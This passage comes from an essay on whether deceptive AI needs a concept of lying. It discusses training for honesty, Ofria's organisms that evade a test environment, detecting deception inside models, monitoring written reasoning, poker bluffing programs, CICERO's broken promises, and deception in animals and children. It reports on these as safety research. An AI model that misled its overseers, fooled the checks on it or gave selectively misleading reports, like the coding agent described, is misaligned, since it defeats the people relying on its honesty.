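Byrnes thinks the story was bound to go badly because the system applies all its intelligence to the bacterium and none to being honest. If it wanted to be honest with its operators as strongly as it wanted to solve the technical problem, it would search for subtle ways its plans might mislead them, and count finding and fixing one as a success.

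An agent can pursue two competing goals without abandoning either. Byrnes's example is an agent that maximises log A + log B, where A could be technical progress and B honesty. If the agent spends a share x of its effort on progress and the rest on honesty, and each grows in proportion to its share, it maximises log x + log(1 − x), which is highest when x is one half. As either share approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the agent never gives up honesty entirely for progress.

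The example shows that such an agent could exist, but not that training would produce one. Another commenter doubted that it would, arguing that inventing a new technology is a concrete target, whereas "avoid deception" rules out a vast and irregular range of behaviour. Developers would have to teach this rule with crude penalties. The penalties might leave the system with reflexes that it later treats as obstacles.

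Byrnes saw no reason in principle why the desire for honesty should lose out, but agreed that penalties may work less well than rewards. If training makes a system avoid thoughts of deception, the system may also avoid asking "might this plan be deceptive?", which an honest planner has to ask. Penalising deceptive thoughts could therefore help produce a system that has the concept of deception but doesn't apply it to its own plans.

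Kokotajlo suggested replacing the block with a judgement about plans. The system would mark down any plan that involved deception, including any plan to look for loopholes. Kokotajlo compared the system to a group running a business who believe that certain rules must not be broken. One of them proposes describing their options as paths through a network, searching for the best path, and hiring contractors to carry it out. The others would recognise this as a way around their rules and refuse unless they could check that the path didn't require the contractors to break those rules.

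One reply was that this check would have to be as capable as the search for plans and improve along with it, so building it is as hard as giving a system any other lasting goal. Another was that the check has no separate place to go, because the same search finds deceptive strategies and learns biology. Kokotajlo still hoped that honesty might be a simple enough goal for a network to learn with careful training early on.

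Both proposals would require the system to have a lie label, meaning that it checks whether its own plans deceive anyone and chooses differently if they do. The critics and Soares disagree mainly about whether training can produce a label that still works when a plan takes an unfamiliar form.

### Deception through selection

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023) takes up Soares's argument with a case that involves no thinking. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to limit how fast they copied. After each mutation, the simulation paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognised the test environment, stopped copying there, and resumed outside it. When Ofria made the test harder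 to recognise, organisms evolved that sped up at random, so some of them passed.

None of these organisms worked out how to fool Ofria, and a search for deceptive thoughts inside them would have found none. The case shows that selection can produce a deception that no individual devised. But it isn't evidence that a planner could mislead people without a concept of lying, because the organisms' behaviour depended on a cue or on chance, and not on Ofria's beliefs.

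According to the post, something similar could happen with a capable AI system that never explicitly thinks about deceiving people. Over a long deployment, the system would try many approaches to its tasks and keep the ones that worked, and some would work because they misled someone. This requires the system to carry lessons from one attempt to the next, or its developers to train it on the results. A model that starts every task afresh could learn this way only within a single task.

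Ofria eventually solved his problem by having the simulation eliminate, in real time, any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. A commenter explained that this worked because the organisms no longer had a more permissive world to return to after the test. This is Soares's first way out, because deception no longer gave the organisms an advantage.

The post proposes finding the structures in a model that represent its objectives and training them directly until they include not deceiving people. This assumes the version of the claim in which the model has the concept of lying, and could realise that it was deceiving someone, but doesn't apply the concept to its own plan. The new objective would give it a reason to do so.

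### Two levels of description

Soares writes about thoughts, but a researcher who looks inside a model finds numbers and operations on them. Angelou and Smith argue that nobody knows a general way to relate the two, and that detecting strategic deception by understanding a model's mechanisms probably requires solving this problem first.

A system can be described at two levels. At the intentional level, we explain what it does by its beliefs and goals. For example, the agent wants approval and believes that a certain report will get it. At the algorithmic level, we explain how the system computes its output, in terms of features and the mechanisms that use them. "The agent is deceiving the overseer" is a description at the intentional level.

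Researchers often hope that a single internal variable matches a single intentional state, as in the example of the "refusal direction". Angelou and Smith also describe three less convenient possibilities. The table applies all four possibilities to the coding agent.

| How deceiving relates to the algorithm | What the coding agent would contain | What a detector could read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple correspondence | One feature that is active whenever the agent plans to mislead | That feature |
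| Combination of simpler states | Separate features for the fault, the overseer's likely belief and the wish for approval | Several features together |
| Redundant representation | Different mechanisms that do the same job in different kinds of report | Each mechanism that researchers have found |
| Tacit representation | A regular pattern of misleading reports, with no variable that stands for it | Nothing specific to deception |

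Angelou and Smith compare the search for a single "deception" variable to a visitor's mistake in a story by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. The visitor sees Oxford's colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, then asks where the university is. The university is the way all these things are organised, not another building.

A commenter thought this went too far, because the refusal direction shows that at least some intentional states have readable counterparts. The commenter added that even when a state has no simple counterpart, it would be useful to learn that it depends on one half of the network and not the other. Smith replied that they didn't really disagree, and that the essay was meant to challenge the assumption that something like the refusal direction must exist for every state that matters.

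Beliefs can also be vaguer than any variable that might represent them. Smith and colleagues describe someone who arrives at the office and realises that they have left their keycard at home. "They believe they left it at home" predicts their behaviour well, but there may be no right answer as to whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just on a flat surface somewhere.

### What a chess program leaves out

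Angelou and Smith illustrate tacit representation with a chess program that plays discovered attacks without having a feature for them. They trace the example to *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an earlier essay by Lewis Smith.

Suppose White's bishop stands between White's rook and Black's queen. The program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each move after that, and counts the pieces left at the end. If the bishop moves away and gives check, Black has to deal with the check, and the rook then takes the queen. A queen is usually worth nine points, so the bishop's move gets a high score and the program plays it. In another game, a knight steps off a diagonal and uncovers a bishop's attack on a rook. The program follows the same routine with different pieces, squares and scores.

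A chess player sees a discovered attack in both games, but the program only compares totals, and none of its variables records whether a move is a discovered attack. A probe might learn to detect sudden jumps in the score, but many other good moves cause them too. Similarly, the coding agent's search could find both a selective report and a well-timed one because each raises the chance of approval, but clear, honest reports often raise it as well.

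The Game of Life has similar patterns. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off by rules that mention only a cell and its neighbours. Small shapes called gliders travel across the grid, and anyone watching can predict where they will go, but no rule mentions gliders.

Angelou and Smith also claim that, in the chess example, no single fact about the algorithm contains the program's knowledge that one move is better than another. But the search ends with a score for each move, which anyone could read. The program does lack a variable for the kind of move it has found.

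Some philosophers would not call any of this representation, because they hold that a system believes something only if an internal structure expresses it. An agent with no lie label then could not believe that it was deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues, who follow Dennett, reject the requirement that a belief be expressed by an internal structure.

### Four possible structures inside a deceptive model

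A detector can work on new cases only if something stays the same from one deception to the next. Smith and colleagues describe four possibilities.

In late 2025, Smith and colleagues judged that models which deceived strategically would mostly write out their intent in their reasoning, because they struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. A monitor could then catch them by reading it. The model need not call its plan deceptive. If it writes "a short report will get approved before the overnight test", the monitor can recognise the plan as deceptive. The approach depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) that one group of researchers at a February 2026 workshop proposed making sure that models can't do enough reasoning for a scheme outside that text.

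In the easy case, a shared feature is active whenever the model deceives, though it need not cause the deception. Even a feature that separates true statements from false ones, whoever makes them, would be useful to a lie detector. But Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception, such as conditioned responses, to rely on separate mechanisms with little in common.

In principle, a system could be a lookup table that stores a ready-made answer to every possible input. Some answers might look like strategic deception, but the stored entries would have no internal pattern from which a classifier could predict the next lie. A full-size table would be impossible to build. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could read about 2,000 word fragments at a time from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows more than 10^9,000 different inputs, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80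 atoms. The example shows only that deceptive behaviour doesn't logically guarantee a shared internal cause.

The chess program illustrates tacit representation. Smith and colleagues regard this case as more realistic than the lookup table, though they doubt that language models search this way. They think a model that reasons at length in internal numbers instead of words might be a closer match, but they had no evidence from such models.

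Their doubt weakens the chess example as a prediction about current language models. A language model learned its internal features from text in which people often discuss lying, while the chess program's search had no such source. The example still shows that a system that regularly deceives doesn't necessarily have a deception feature, so researchers have to look for one.

### Imperfect detectors and component abilities

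Several readers of Angelou and Smith thought the pair asked too much of a detector. One proposed the simpler plan of detecting lies. If models represent facts in a simple way, this reader argued, developers can catch a model that believes one thing and asserts another. If strategic deception always involves such a lie, catching every lie would be enough.

Smith doubted both steps. A model may have a readable representation of "Paris is in France" without having one of "this safeguard is adequate". Deception also doesn't always involve a lie, since a speaker may tell people what they want to hear without knowing or caring whether it is true. The coding agent's selective report also deceives without lying, though a falsehood detector could still catch the agent's outright lies.

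Another reader expected many halfway solutions to be very useful in practice. Smith conceded that the essay may have been overconfident, and that a probe trained on labelled examples might not require a theory of how the two levels relate. But someone still has to decide which examples count as lying, and that depends on what the model believes. The researchers at the FAR.AI workshop almost unanimously supported a rule that people working on detectors should explain how they establish whether a model is really lying. They also strongly supported stating exactly what a detector is meant to find, such as deceptive intent, known falsehoods or contradictions between a prompt and a response.

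Angelou and Smith's own proposal is to stop looking for deception as a single thing and study the abilities it probably requires:

- a model of the world, including how others will respond to the system's actions;
- a model of itself, such as whether it is in training or in use;
- a model of the user's knowledge and preferences;
- the pursuit of a goal over a long period;
- reasoning that the overseer can't see, which helps if someone is monitoring the written reasoning.

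Models use many of these abilities in ordinary work, so researchers can collect plenty of examples and train a classifier to recognise when a model is using one, even if they don't fully understand the mechanism. They don't have to wait for a model to scheme against them, by which time the damage may be done. Angelou and Smith admit that some of the components might be tacit too, and that they would not know how to proceed if the important ones were.

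This approach suits belief-directed planning fairly well. A planner that chooses reports for their effect on the overseer has to predict the overseer's beliefs, so a detector could look for that prediction even if the planner has no concept of lying. But honest tutoring also involves predicting someone's beliefs, so the detector would also have to register whether the model is choosing its words to produce a false belief.

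Soares's laboratory system would be harder to catch. A classifier trained to detect modelling of people's beliefs would have nothing to detect, because the system represents only how often the operators check. Its developers had already trained it to stop thinking about operator review, but it reached the same result by searching a network.

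## Bluffing programs, deceptive animals and young children

Language models learn from so much writing about liars that it is hard to know what they would do without the concept of lying. Poker programs don't have the concept, nothing suggests that dogs or ravens do, and young children have only part of it. All of them mislead others anyway, though it is often unclear whether they do it by predicting what others will believe.

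### Why it pays to bet the worst card

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduces poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players each put one unit into the pot (the ante) and draw one of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player either bets another unit or passes. If the first player passes, the second may bet or pass. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the ante. If a player calls or both pass, the higher card wins the pot.

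Bluffing here means betting with a 1, which loses whenever the other player calls. It can still pay, because the other player may fold.

Suppose the first player bets. An opponent with a 3 will call and an opponent with a 1 will fold, so only an opponent with a 2 has a real decision. The first player gains nothing by opening with a bet on a 2, so the bet must come from a 1 or a 3. Folding costs the opponent 1. Calling wins 2 against a bluff and loses 2 against a 3. If a share q of the bets are bluffs, calling is worth

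2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2

This equals −1, the payoff from folding, when q is one quarter, which means one bluff for every three bets with a 3. The first player is equally likely to draw either card, so the solution is to bet with a 1 only a third as often as with a 3.

| How often the first player bets a 1 | Share of bets that are bluffs | Calling with a 2 | Folding a 2 | Opponent's best reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
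| Never | 0 | −2 | −1 | Always fold |
| One third as often as a 3 | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | Either |
| As often as a 3 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | Always call |

A first player who never bluffs wins only the ante when betting a 3 against a 2, because the opponent always folds. A first player who bluffs too much loses two units each time the opponent calls a bluff. The opponent cannot exploit a bluffing rate of one third.

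A similar calculation gives the opponent's calling rate. A first player who passes with a 1 always loses the ante of 1. Betting with the 1 loses 2 if the opponent has a 3. If the opponent has a 2 and calls with probability c, the bet is worth 1 − 3c on average. The two cases are equally likely, so a bluff is worth −0.5 − 1.5c. Kuhn's second player calls with a 2 one third of the time, which makes bluffing worth −1, the same as passing.

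The first player doesn't have to bluff and does just as well by always passing at first, even with a 3. The second player has only one optimal strategy, which includes bluffing with a 1 a third of the time after the first player passes. How often a player should bluff also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, even when nothing else about the game changes, including anything to do with honesty. If the bet is half the ante, the first player should bluff one fifth as often as they bet a 3. If the bet is twice the ante, Kuhn's solution has no bluffing.

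The bluff does affect what the opponent believes. An opponent holding a 2 first thinks the bettor is equally likely to have a 1 or a 3, and after the bet should think a 3 is three times as likely. If the bettor has a 1, the bet raises the opponent's confidence in the wrong card from 50% to 75%. Like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the opponent may know exactly how often this happens and still be misled on this hand, though the bluffer, unlike the prosecutor, has seen the card.

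### Bluffing through self-play

Real poker is far too big for this kind of algebra. Two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus, a program that beat four top professionals at this game over 120,000 hands. It learned its strategy by playing simulated hands against itself, without data from human games.

The method is called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program starts by playing at random. After a simulated hand, it calculates how each alternative to its decisions would have done. It can do this because it also controls the other side. For each action it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than its average play. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

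Kuhn's game is small enough to show how this process produces a bluff. Suppose the copy that plays second calls with a 2 only one time in five. Betting with a 1 then loses 0.8 on average, while passing loses 1, so the regret for betting rises and the first copy bluffs more. Calling with a 2 now does better on average, so the second copy calls more. Once it calls half the time, a bluff loses 1.25 on average, and the first copy bluffs less. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all this play approaches a strategy that no opponent can expect to beat.

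Two years later, Brown and Sandholm extended the approach to six players with a program called Pluribus, described in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. The mathematical guarantee doesn't hold for six players, but Pluribus beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

During a game, Pluribus improves on that strategy by searching ahead. It calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balances these choices, and then plays the action for the hand it has. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* (2019) explains that this balance matters because if a player never bluffs, opponents know to fold whenever that player bets big.

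Pluribus uses the same calculation to bluff and to bet on a strong hand, so it has no separate bluffing routine for a researcher to find. A researcher could still find every bluff by comparing its bets with its cards.

It also seems unlikely that these programs got the idea of bluffing indirectly from people. Libratus did consider bet sizes that earlier poker programs commonly used, but that is very different from being taught to bluff. Pluribus also plays differently from good players. It often makes the "donk bet", opening a round with a bet after ending the previous one with a call, which is conventionally considered a mistake.

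It is less clear whether Pluribus is a belief-directed planner. It tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current point with each possible hand. An opponent who knew its strategy could use the same figures, with Bayes' rule, to work out which hands it might hold. In that sense, the calculation includes an observer's beliefs, but the observer is an imaginary one who knows the program's strategy. Pluribus doesn't adapt to the habits of the people it is playing.

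The test that Smith and colleagues proposed is to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. If someone convinced a player at the table that Pluribus never bluffs, Pluribus would play exactly as before. A human bluffer who noticed that an opponent believed this about them would take advantage of it. By contrast with Pluribus, the coding agent with the faulty booking program switched from a selective report to an outright lie when its overseer became warier. Poker programs show that bluffing can come from payoffs and search without any concept of lying, but they don't show a system adjusting its deception to what a particular person thinks.

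### CICERO's promises

CICERO comes closer to doing that, because it had to negotiate. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn, players bargain privately in pairs, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nobody has to keep a promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered the program anonymously in 40 online games in 2022, and it scored more than twice the human average (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

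The program had two main parts. A planner predicted what the other players would do, given the board and the conversations so far, and chose moves for CICERO. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the messages. It had learned first from internet text and then from over 40,000 human games, which contained almost 13 million messages. The planner gave the language model an "intent", a list of moves that CICERO and the player it was writing to were supposed to make, and the language model turned it into English.

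Bakhtin and colleagues tried to make CICERO honest. Human players often say one thing and do another, so a language model trained on messages labelled with the senders' real moves would have learned that words and intents need not match. Instead, they used a lie detector to pick out games in which players seemed to be telling the truth about their orders, trained a second model on those games, and had it label every training message with the moves that the words implied. During play, the intent for the current turn was the move CICERO planned to make. They described the result as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

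In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts and called CICERO "an expert liar". In their main example, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO can't just have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack before it made the promise to England.

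CICERO also committed ordinary betrayals, such as agreeing with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards suggesting to Germany that they attack England. In another game, its servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The girlfriend message is the easiest to explain without any planning. It has nothing to do with moves, which are all the planner deals with, and it is the kind of excuse people type in online games. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have made the other player trust CICERO more. Perhaps it did, but the planner couldn't represent that, because it modelled conversation only in terms of moves in the current turn, not its effect on relationships later in the game.

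The North Sea promise is harder to interpret. Between people, it would be a premeditated lie, but CICERO could have produced it in other ways. The planner supplied intents only for the current turn. Intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about a later turn didn't have to match what the planner later chose. The language model also sometimes strayed from its instructions. Experts who checked its unfiltered messages in 126 situations found about 7% inconsistent with the plan, and in a separate test, the filter meant to catch such messages caught only 65% of them. The transcript doesn't show which explanation is right, but a record of the intents behind each message might.

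CICERO's message filtering gives a better reason to think that its design favoured deception, one that doesn't depend on any single transcript. An honest program can give away its plans, for instance by telling a neighbour which territory it is about to attack. To prevent this, Bakhtin and colleagues added another filter. For each draft message, CICERO predicted how every player would act after it, and it dropped drafts that made its own intended move less valuable. The filter ignored whether a message was true, and it would tend to remove a frank warning to England but let a friendly remark through. CICERO therefore chose its words partly for their predicted effect on other people, although nothing in that step classified a message as deceptive. It predicted people's moves, though, and considered their beliefs only indirectly.

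Park and colleagues define deception by its function, much as Duan and colleagues do, and CICERO's pattern of broken promises fits that definition fairly easily. Under a definition that requires intent, whether CICERO deceived anyone would depend on what its planner was doing when CICERO sent each message.

### Could anyone have seen a betrayal coming?

People who discuss AI safety online have argued over whether a perfect view of CICERO's internals would show deception. Some say it would not, because CICERO sincerely reports its current plan and then attacks when the plan changes. On this view, it can mislead people just by forecasting its own behaviour poorly, and training might even favour poor forecasts because they make its promises more convincing. Others reply that a competent planner must have considered the attack before making it, so someone who could see the value it gave each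 option would know how close it was to turning on an ally.

CICERO's design supports some of each. When it chose its final move, it added a small bonus to moves that a human player would be likely to make after the same conversation. Nothing else at that stage favoured keeping its word. The bonus was weaker than the one it used to predict other players' moves, so conversation affected those predictions more than its own choice. CICERO broke a promise when the expected gain from doing so was bigger than the bonus. An engineer could print out both numbers, but they would look much the same for any profitable move that people seldom make, even one that breaks no promise. To identify the betrayals, the engineer would have to compare the move with what CICERO had said.

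Researchers have since made comparisons of this kind. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) used CICERO's intents as a record of what it planned. They also counted a commitment as broken whenever a player said it would make a move but left that move out of its final orders. They acknowledge that this catches honest changes of plan as well as lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses CICERO's own reward model to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. The reward model has no entry for deception, so the detector infers it from what each side stands to gain or lose.

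Deception may have contributed little to CICERO's success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games in which people played against it and marked which messages were lies. CICERO won nearly all of them, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. In another 180 games, CICERO played against copies of itself, some of which could send messages while the rest stayed silent. The most useful kind of messaging gained about 0.2 territories more than sending random old messages, an effect that could easily be zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 territories. Messages might matter more against people, but CICERO seems to have won mostly by good tactics.

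### Dogs, apes and ravens

In 1990, Byrne and Whiten published 253 anecdotal records of monkeys and apes misleading each other. In one of the best-known cases, a young baboon came across an adult female who had just dug up some food. He screamed as if she had attacked him, his mother chased the other female away, and he ate the food. He may have foreseen what his mother would think, or he may have screamed near food once before, for some other reason, and learned that it worked. We can't tell which from a single observation, and the same is true of the dog that whines at the door.

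Heberlein, Manser and Turner tried a controlled version with 27 pet dogs in 2017. Each dog got to know two women, one who always gave it the food she found and one who always kept the food for herself. Of three covered boxes, one held sausage, one a dry biscuit and one nothing. The dog could lead one of the women to a box and then lead its owner to one, and the owner would let it eat whatever was inside. A dog that led the selfish woman to the empty box could still get the sausage from its owner.

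The dogs led the generous partner to the sausage more often than chance would predict. By the second day of testing, they led the selfish partner to it less often than chance would predict, and they led her to the empty box more often than they led the generous partner there.

The experiment varied what the two partners did with food but not what they knew. A dog could do all this by learning that sausage disappears when one partner reaches it. To show planning over beliefs, an experimenter would have to keep the partner and the payoffs the same and change only what the partner had seen. If she had watched someone put the sausage in the left-hand box, leading her to the right-hand one would be pointless, and a dog that understood this would stop doing it.

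In 2001, Hare, Call and Tomasello had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one, which would take any food it knew about. The subordinate was more likely to go for the food if its rival hadn't seen where the experimenters hid it, or if they replaced a rival that had watched with one that hadn't. This is hard to explain by a simple habit of avoiding dominant animals. But it is not quite deception, because the subordinate takes advantage of its rival's ignorance without causing it.

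The results from this line of work have not always been replicated. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli reported in 2002 that they could not reproduce an earlier experiment by the same group on whether chimpanzees know what a rival can see. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello reproduced the effect in 2007 and argued that it depends on how the cages are arranged, because the animals need enough room for real competition.

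Ravens and jays hide food and steal each other's stores, so they have good reason to care who is watching. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner let ravens learn to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, a raven hid food in that room while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven next door. When the peephole was open, but not when it was closed, the raven hid its food quickly and returned to it less often, much as it did when a rival was in plain view. It couldn't see another bird, so it can't have been reacting to a rival's gaze. Apparently it used its own experience of peeping to work out that another bird could do the same.

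The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has long argued that experiments like these can't show that an animal understands seeing or knowing. Whenever an animal could reason "she saw it, so she knows", it could instead follow a rule about behaviour, such as "don't go for food that a rival has been facing". That rule predicts the same actions without requiring any idea of seeing or knowing. The peephole experiment was designed to avoid this problem by giving the birds no chance to learn a rule about rivals and peepholes. But a determined sceptic can still propose a rule that combines a sound with an open hole.

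In 2012, van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk also made the sceptical case, by building a simulated jay. Real scrub-jays move their food after another bird has watched them hide it, and many researchers took this as a sign that the jays understand what the other bird knows. The simulated jay had no such understanding. Being watched raised its stress, stress made it hide more food, and it moved food around much as real jays do. Thom and Clayton soon reported that stress doesn't explain what real jays do. But in 2021, Amodio and colleagues found little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their food according to what another bird can see or wants, although earlier studies had suggested that they do.

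Povinelli's objection also applies to tests of the coding agent. If the agent mentions a fault only when the overseer has already opened the test log, it may just have learned a rule about open logs. A better test would have the overseer learn of the fault in a way the agent has never encountered in training.

### Children who deceive before they know what a lie is

Children do come to understand lying, and researchers can ask them about it, so they can compare children's deceptive behavior with their understanding of lying.

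Chandler, Fritz and Hala reported in 1989 that children start deceiving very early. Fifty children between two and a half and five years old played a board game in which a puppet hid treasure in one of several containers and left inky footprints on the way. The children had to stop an adult from finding the treasure. Even the youngest wiped away the tracks, and some laid false ones to an empty container.

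Sodian, Taylor, Harris and Perner repeated the idea in 1991 and reached a different conclusion. In their version, children under four needed a lot of prompting before they laid a false trail. They were also about as likely to lay one to help the other person as to mislead them, and they seemed to enjoy making tracks. Hala, Chandler and Fritz responded the same year with experiments in which three-year-olds did treat the two aims differently. The disagreement is about whether these children intended to affect what the other person believed, which is much the same question as in the debate over the jays.

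Plain denials are easier to study. In 1989, Lewis, Stanger and Sullivan told each of 33 three-year-olds not to peek at a toy, then left the child alone with it. Of the 29 who peeked, 11 denied it, 11 admitted it and seven gave no answer. A child who denies peeking knows the denial is false, but it takes very little planning, because the child may have learned only that saying "yes" leads to trouble.

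Another experiment suggests that such children have trouble with beliefs in particular. Sodian and Frith reported in 1992 that three-year-olds would lock a box to keep a thief puppet from a sweet, but when the box had no lock, they mostly failed to tell the thief that it was locked. The children understood the goal, which was the same in both cases, but had trouble achieving it by influencing what the thief believed.

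Young children take longer to master the word "lie". In 1984, Wimmer, Gruber and Perner told children stories in which a speaker who had been misled passed on something false in good faith. Many of the younger children said that he had lied, even when they had correctly explained that he didn't know the truth. Yet they often took his good intentions into account when deciding whether he deserved a reward. They understood the difference between a mistake and a deception, but they used "lie" for anything false. Siegal and Peterson later found that preschool children do better if the question offers a choice between "a lie" and "a mistake", so part of the difficulty may come from how adults ask.

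A child with this early concept of lying resembles a detector that looks only for false statements. It would flag an honest mistake and miss "All 40 tests pass", which is true but misleading. Many children have this concept at an age when they already mislead people on purpose, so deception doesn't seem to require the adult concept. However, these children do have some concept of a lie, so they are weaker evidence than the poker programs that a deceiver needs no such concept at all.

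In 2015, Ding, Wellman and colleagues tested whether understanding minds causes children to deceive. They took a few dozen three-year-olds in China who had never misled the experimenter in a game. The child hid a sweet under one of two cups and the experimenter asked where it was. If the child pointed to the right cup, the experimenter kept the sweet. The researchers then taught some of the children about mental states, for example that someone who hasn't looked inside a box won't know what is in it. They taught the others about physical objects.

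After the training on what people know and believe, children who had always given the sweet away began to deceive the experimenter regularly, and were still doing so more than a month later. The other group deceived significantly less. Deception increased because the trained children could now see how to win. Of the human evidence, this result is the closest to the claim about AI systems, since improving the ability to predict beliefs was enough to produce deception in children who already had a reason to deceive. However, the sample was small, and the game had only two cups, so a child who understood that the experimenter believed whatever they were told needed little further planning.

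More complicated planning over other minds comes later. Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, asked children to influence an animal in a cartoon. To get a monkey to go to a chair where there was nothing to eat, the children had to both put its second-favourite snack there, so that it would believe there was food, and take away its favourite snack elsewhere, so that it would want the second-favourite. To get the monkey off the chair, they only had to change either the belief or the desire.

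Children aged eight to ten chose to change both things 94% of the time when they wanted to make the animal go somewhere, and 63% of the time when they wanted to make it leave. Children aged five to seven did so 78% and 74% of the time, which is no real difference. Each group had 42 children. Another 42 of the younger children only predicted what would happen, and they didn't expect changing both things to work better than changing one. Most children have been lying for years by that age, so their early lies must depend on something simpler than a full causal model of another mind, either a forecast about a single belief or a habit that has worked before.

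### What separates these cases from language models

The poker programs show that a system can mislead its opponents very well without representing lying at all. Pluribus is therefore a problem for the claim that deception always requires the concept of lying. The studies of animals and children also show that a deceiver's understanding of minds can be quite limited, although in most of them it is still uncertain how much the subjects understood.

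But like the chess program, none of these deceivers learned its skill from a large body of writing about lying. Pluribus learned from playing poker, and a raven learns from its own experience. A language model that learns to predict an overseer's beliefs does so from the same text that describes what a liar is, and its ability to plan may be hard to separate from what it learned about lying.

CICERO is a partial exception. Its language model had learned from internet text and from millions of messages between people who often betrayed each other, so it may well have had some representation of lying. But a separate planner chose the moves, and it received none of that representation, only moves, probabilities and expected scores. A modern language model that plans its own report produces language and plans in the same network, so its planning is not separated from any representation of lying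 it may have.

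## What models learn about lying from human text

The strongest argument against the claim is that a language model learns about planning and about liars from the same text. If it learned how beliefs and persuasion work from stories in which people deceive each other, it should recognise deception when its own plan works the same way.

### Why predicting text rewards a concept of lying

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, largely by reinforcing the answers they prefer.

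*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what the first stage requires with a short story that a pre-trained model helped to write. Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference, which hurts her chances. Predicting text like this requires some model of what Linda believes and what David knows and wants, which is most of what a system needs to plan over someone else's beliefs.

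The rest of the story also depends on whether David misled anyone on purpose. If he did and Linda finds out, she will probably feel betrayed. If he had just been too busy to write a good reference, the damage would be the same but the story would continue differently. Trials, detective novels and forum arguments depend on the same distinction. A model will predict such text better if it tracks whether somebody caused a false belief on purpose, as well as who believes what.

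Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) make a simpler version of this argument, about truth instead of lying, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They suggest that false statements tend to appear together. A document that contains the claim that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also contain the claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

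They tested this with tiny artificial documents, each containing two facts. In a share ρ of the documents both facts were correct, and in the rest both were random. If there are many possible wrong answers, a model that works out which kind of document it is reading reduces its average prediction error on the second fact by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. That is 1 bit when half the documents are correct, 0.47 when 90% are, and 0.08 when 99% are. Even at 99%, small networks first memorised the facts and then, much later in training, developed an internal direction that separated true documents from false ones. Nobody had told them which were which.

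The evidence that real text clusters in this way is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this kind usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so many of the "false" events may be ones that a truthful article says did not happen. A truth direction is also only part of a concept of lying, because someone who believes the moon landing was a hoax can write falsehoods about it without lying.

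The argument also has to hold for the assistant that post-training produces. Marks and colleagues think it does, because post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model can already portray. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes. They expect the model to represent the assistant's deception much as it represents the deception of people in its training text.

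Some evidence suggests that post-trained models mostly reuse features learned in pre-training. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training typically still work afterwards, and Marks and colleagues cite a study that found under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. But they add that features carried over from human text may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will notice the familiar features and overlook the rest.

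### Three steps from having the concept to using it

The argument concludes that a deceptive planner will have an active lie label. Getting there takes three steps:

1. The model has a concept of lying.
2. The concept becomes active when the model processes situations that resemble the lies it has read about, even if nobody uses the word.
3. The concept becomes active on the model's own conduct, while it is choosing what to do.

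The third step is the weakest. In human writing, the person who calls something a lie is usually a narrator, an accuser or a liar who confesses later. Nothing in a dishonest advertisement labels its claims as lies. A model might still infer that the advertiser is lying, because this helps it predict the rest of the advertisement, but that inference is about the advertiser, not the model itself.

### Evidence that models have the concept

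Researchers found the first parts of the concept of lying in models between 2022 and 2024. Several groups reported directions in models' internal activity that separated true statements from false ones. According to Ravfogel and colleagues' summary of this work, a single boundary separates "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital city of France is Rome", and pushing the activity along such a direction makes a model's answers more truthful. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found features for traits such as secrecy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each feature was strongly active on text in which people showed the trait, and adding it made the assistant show the trait too.

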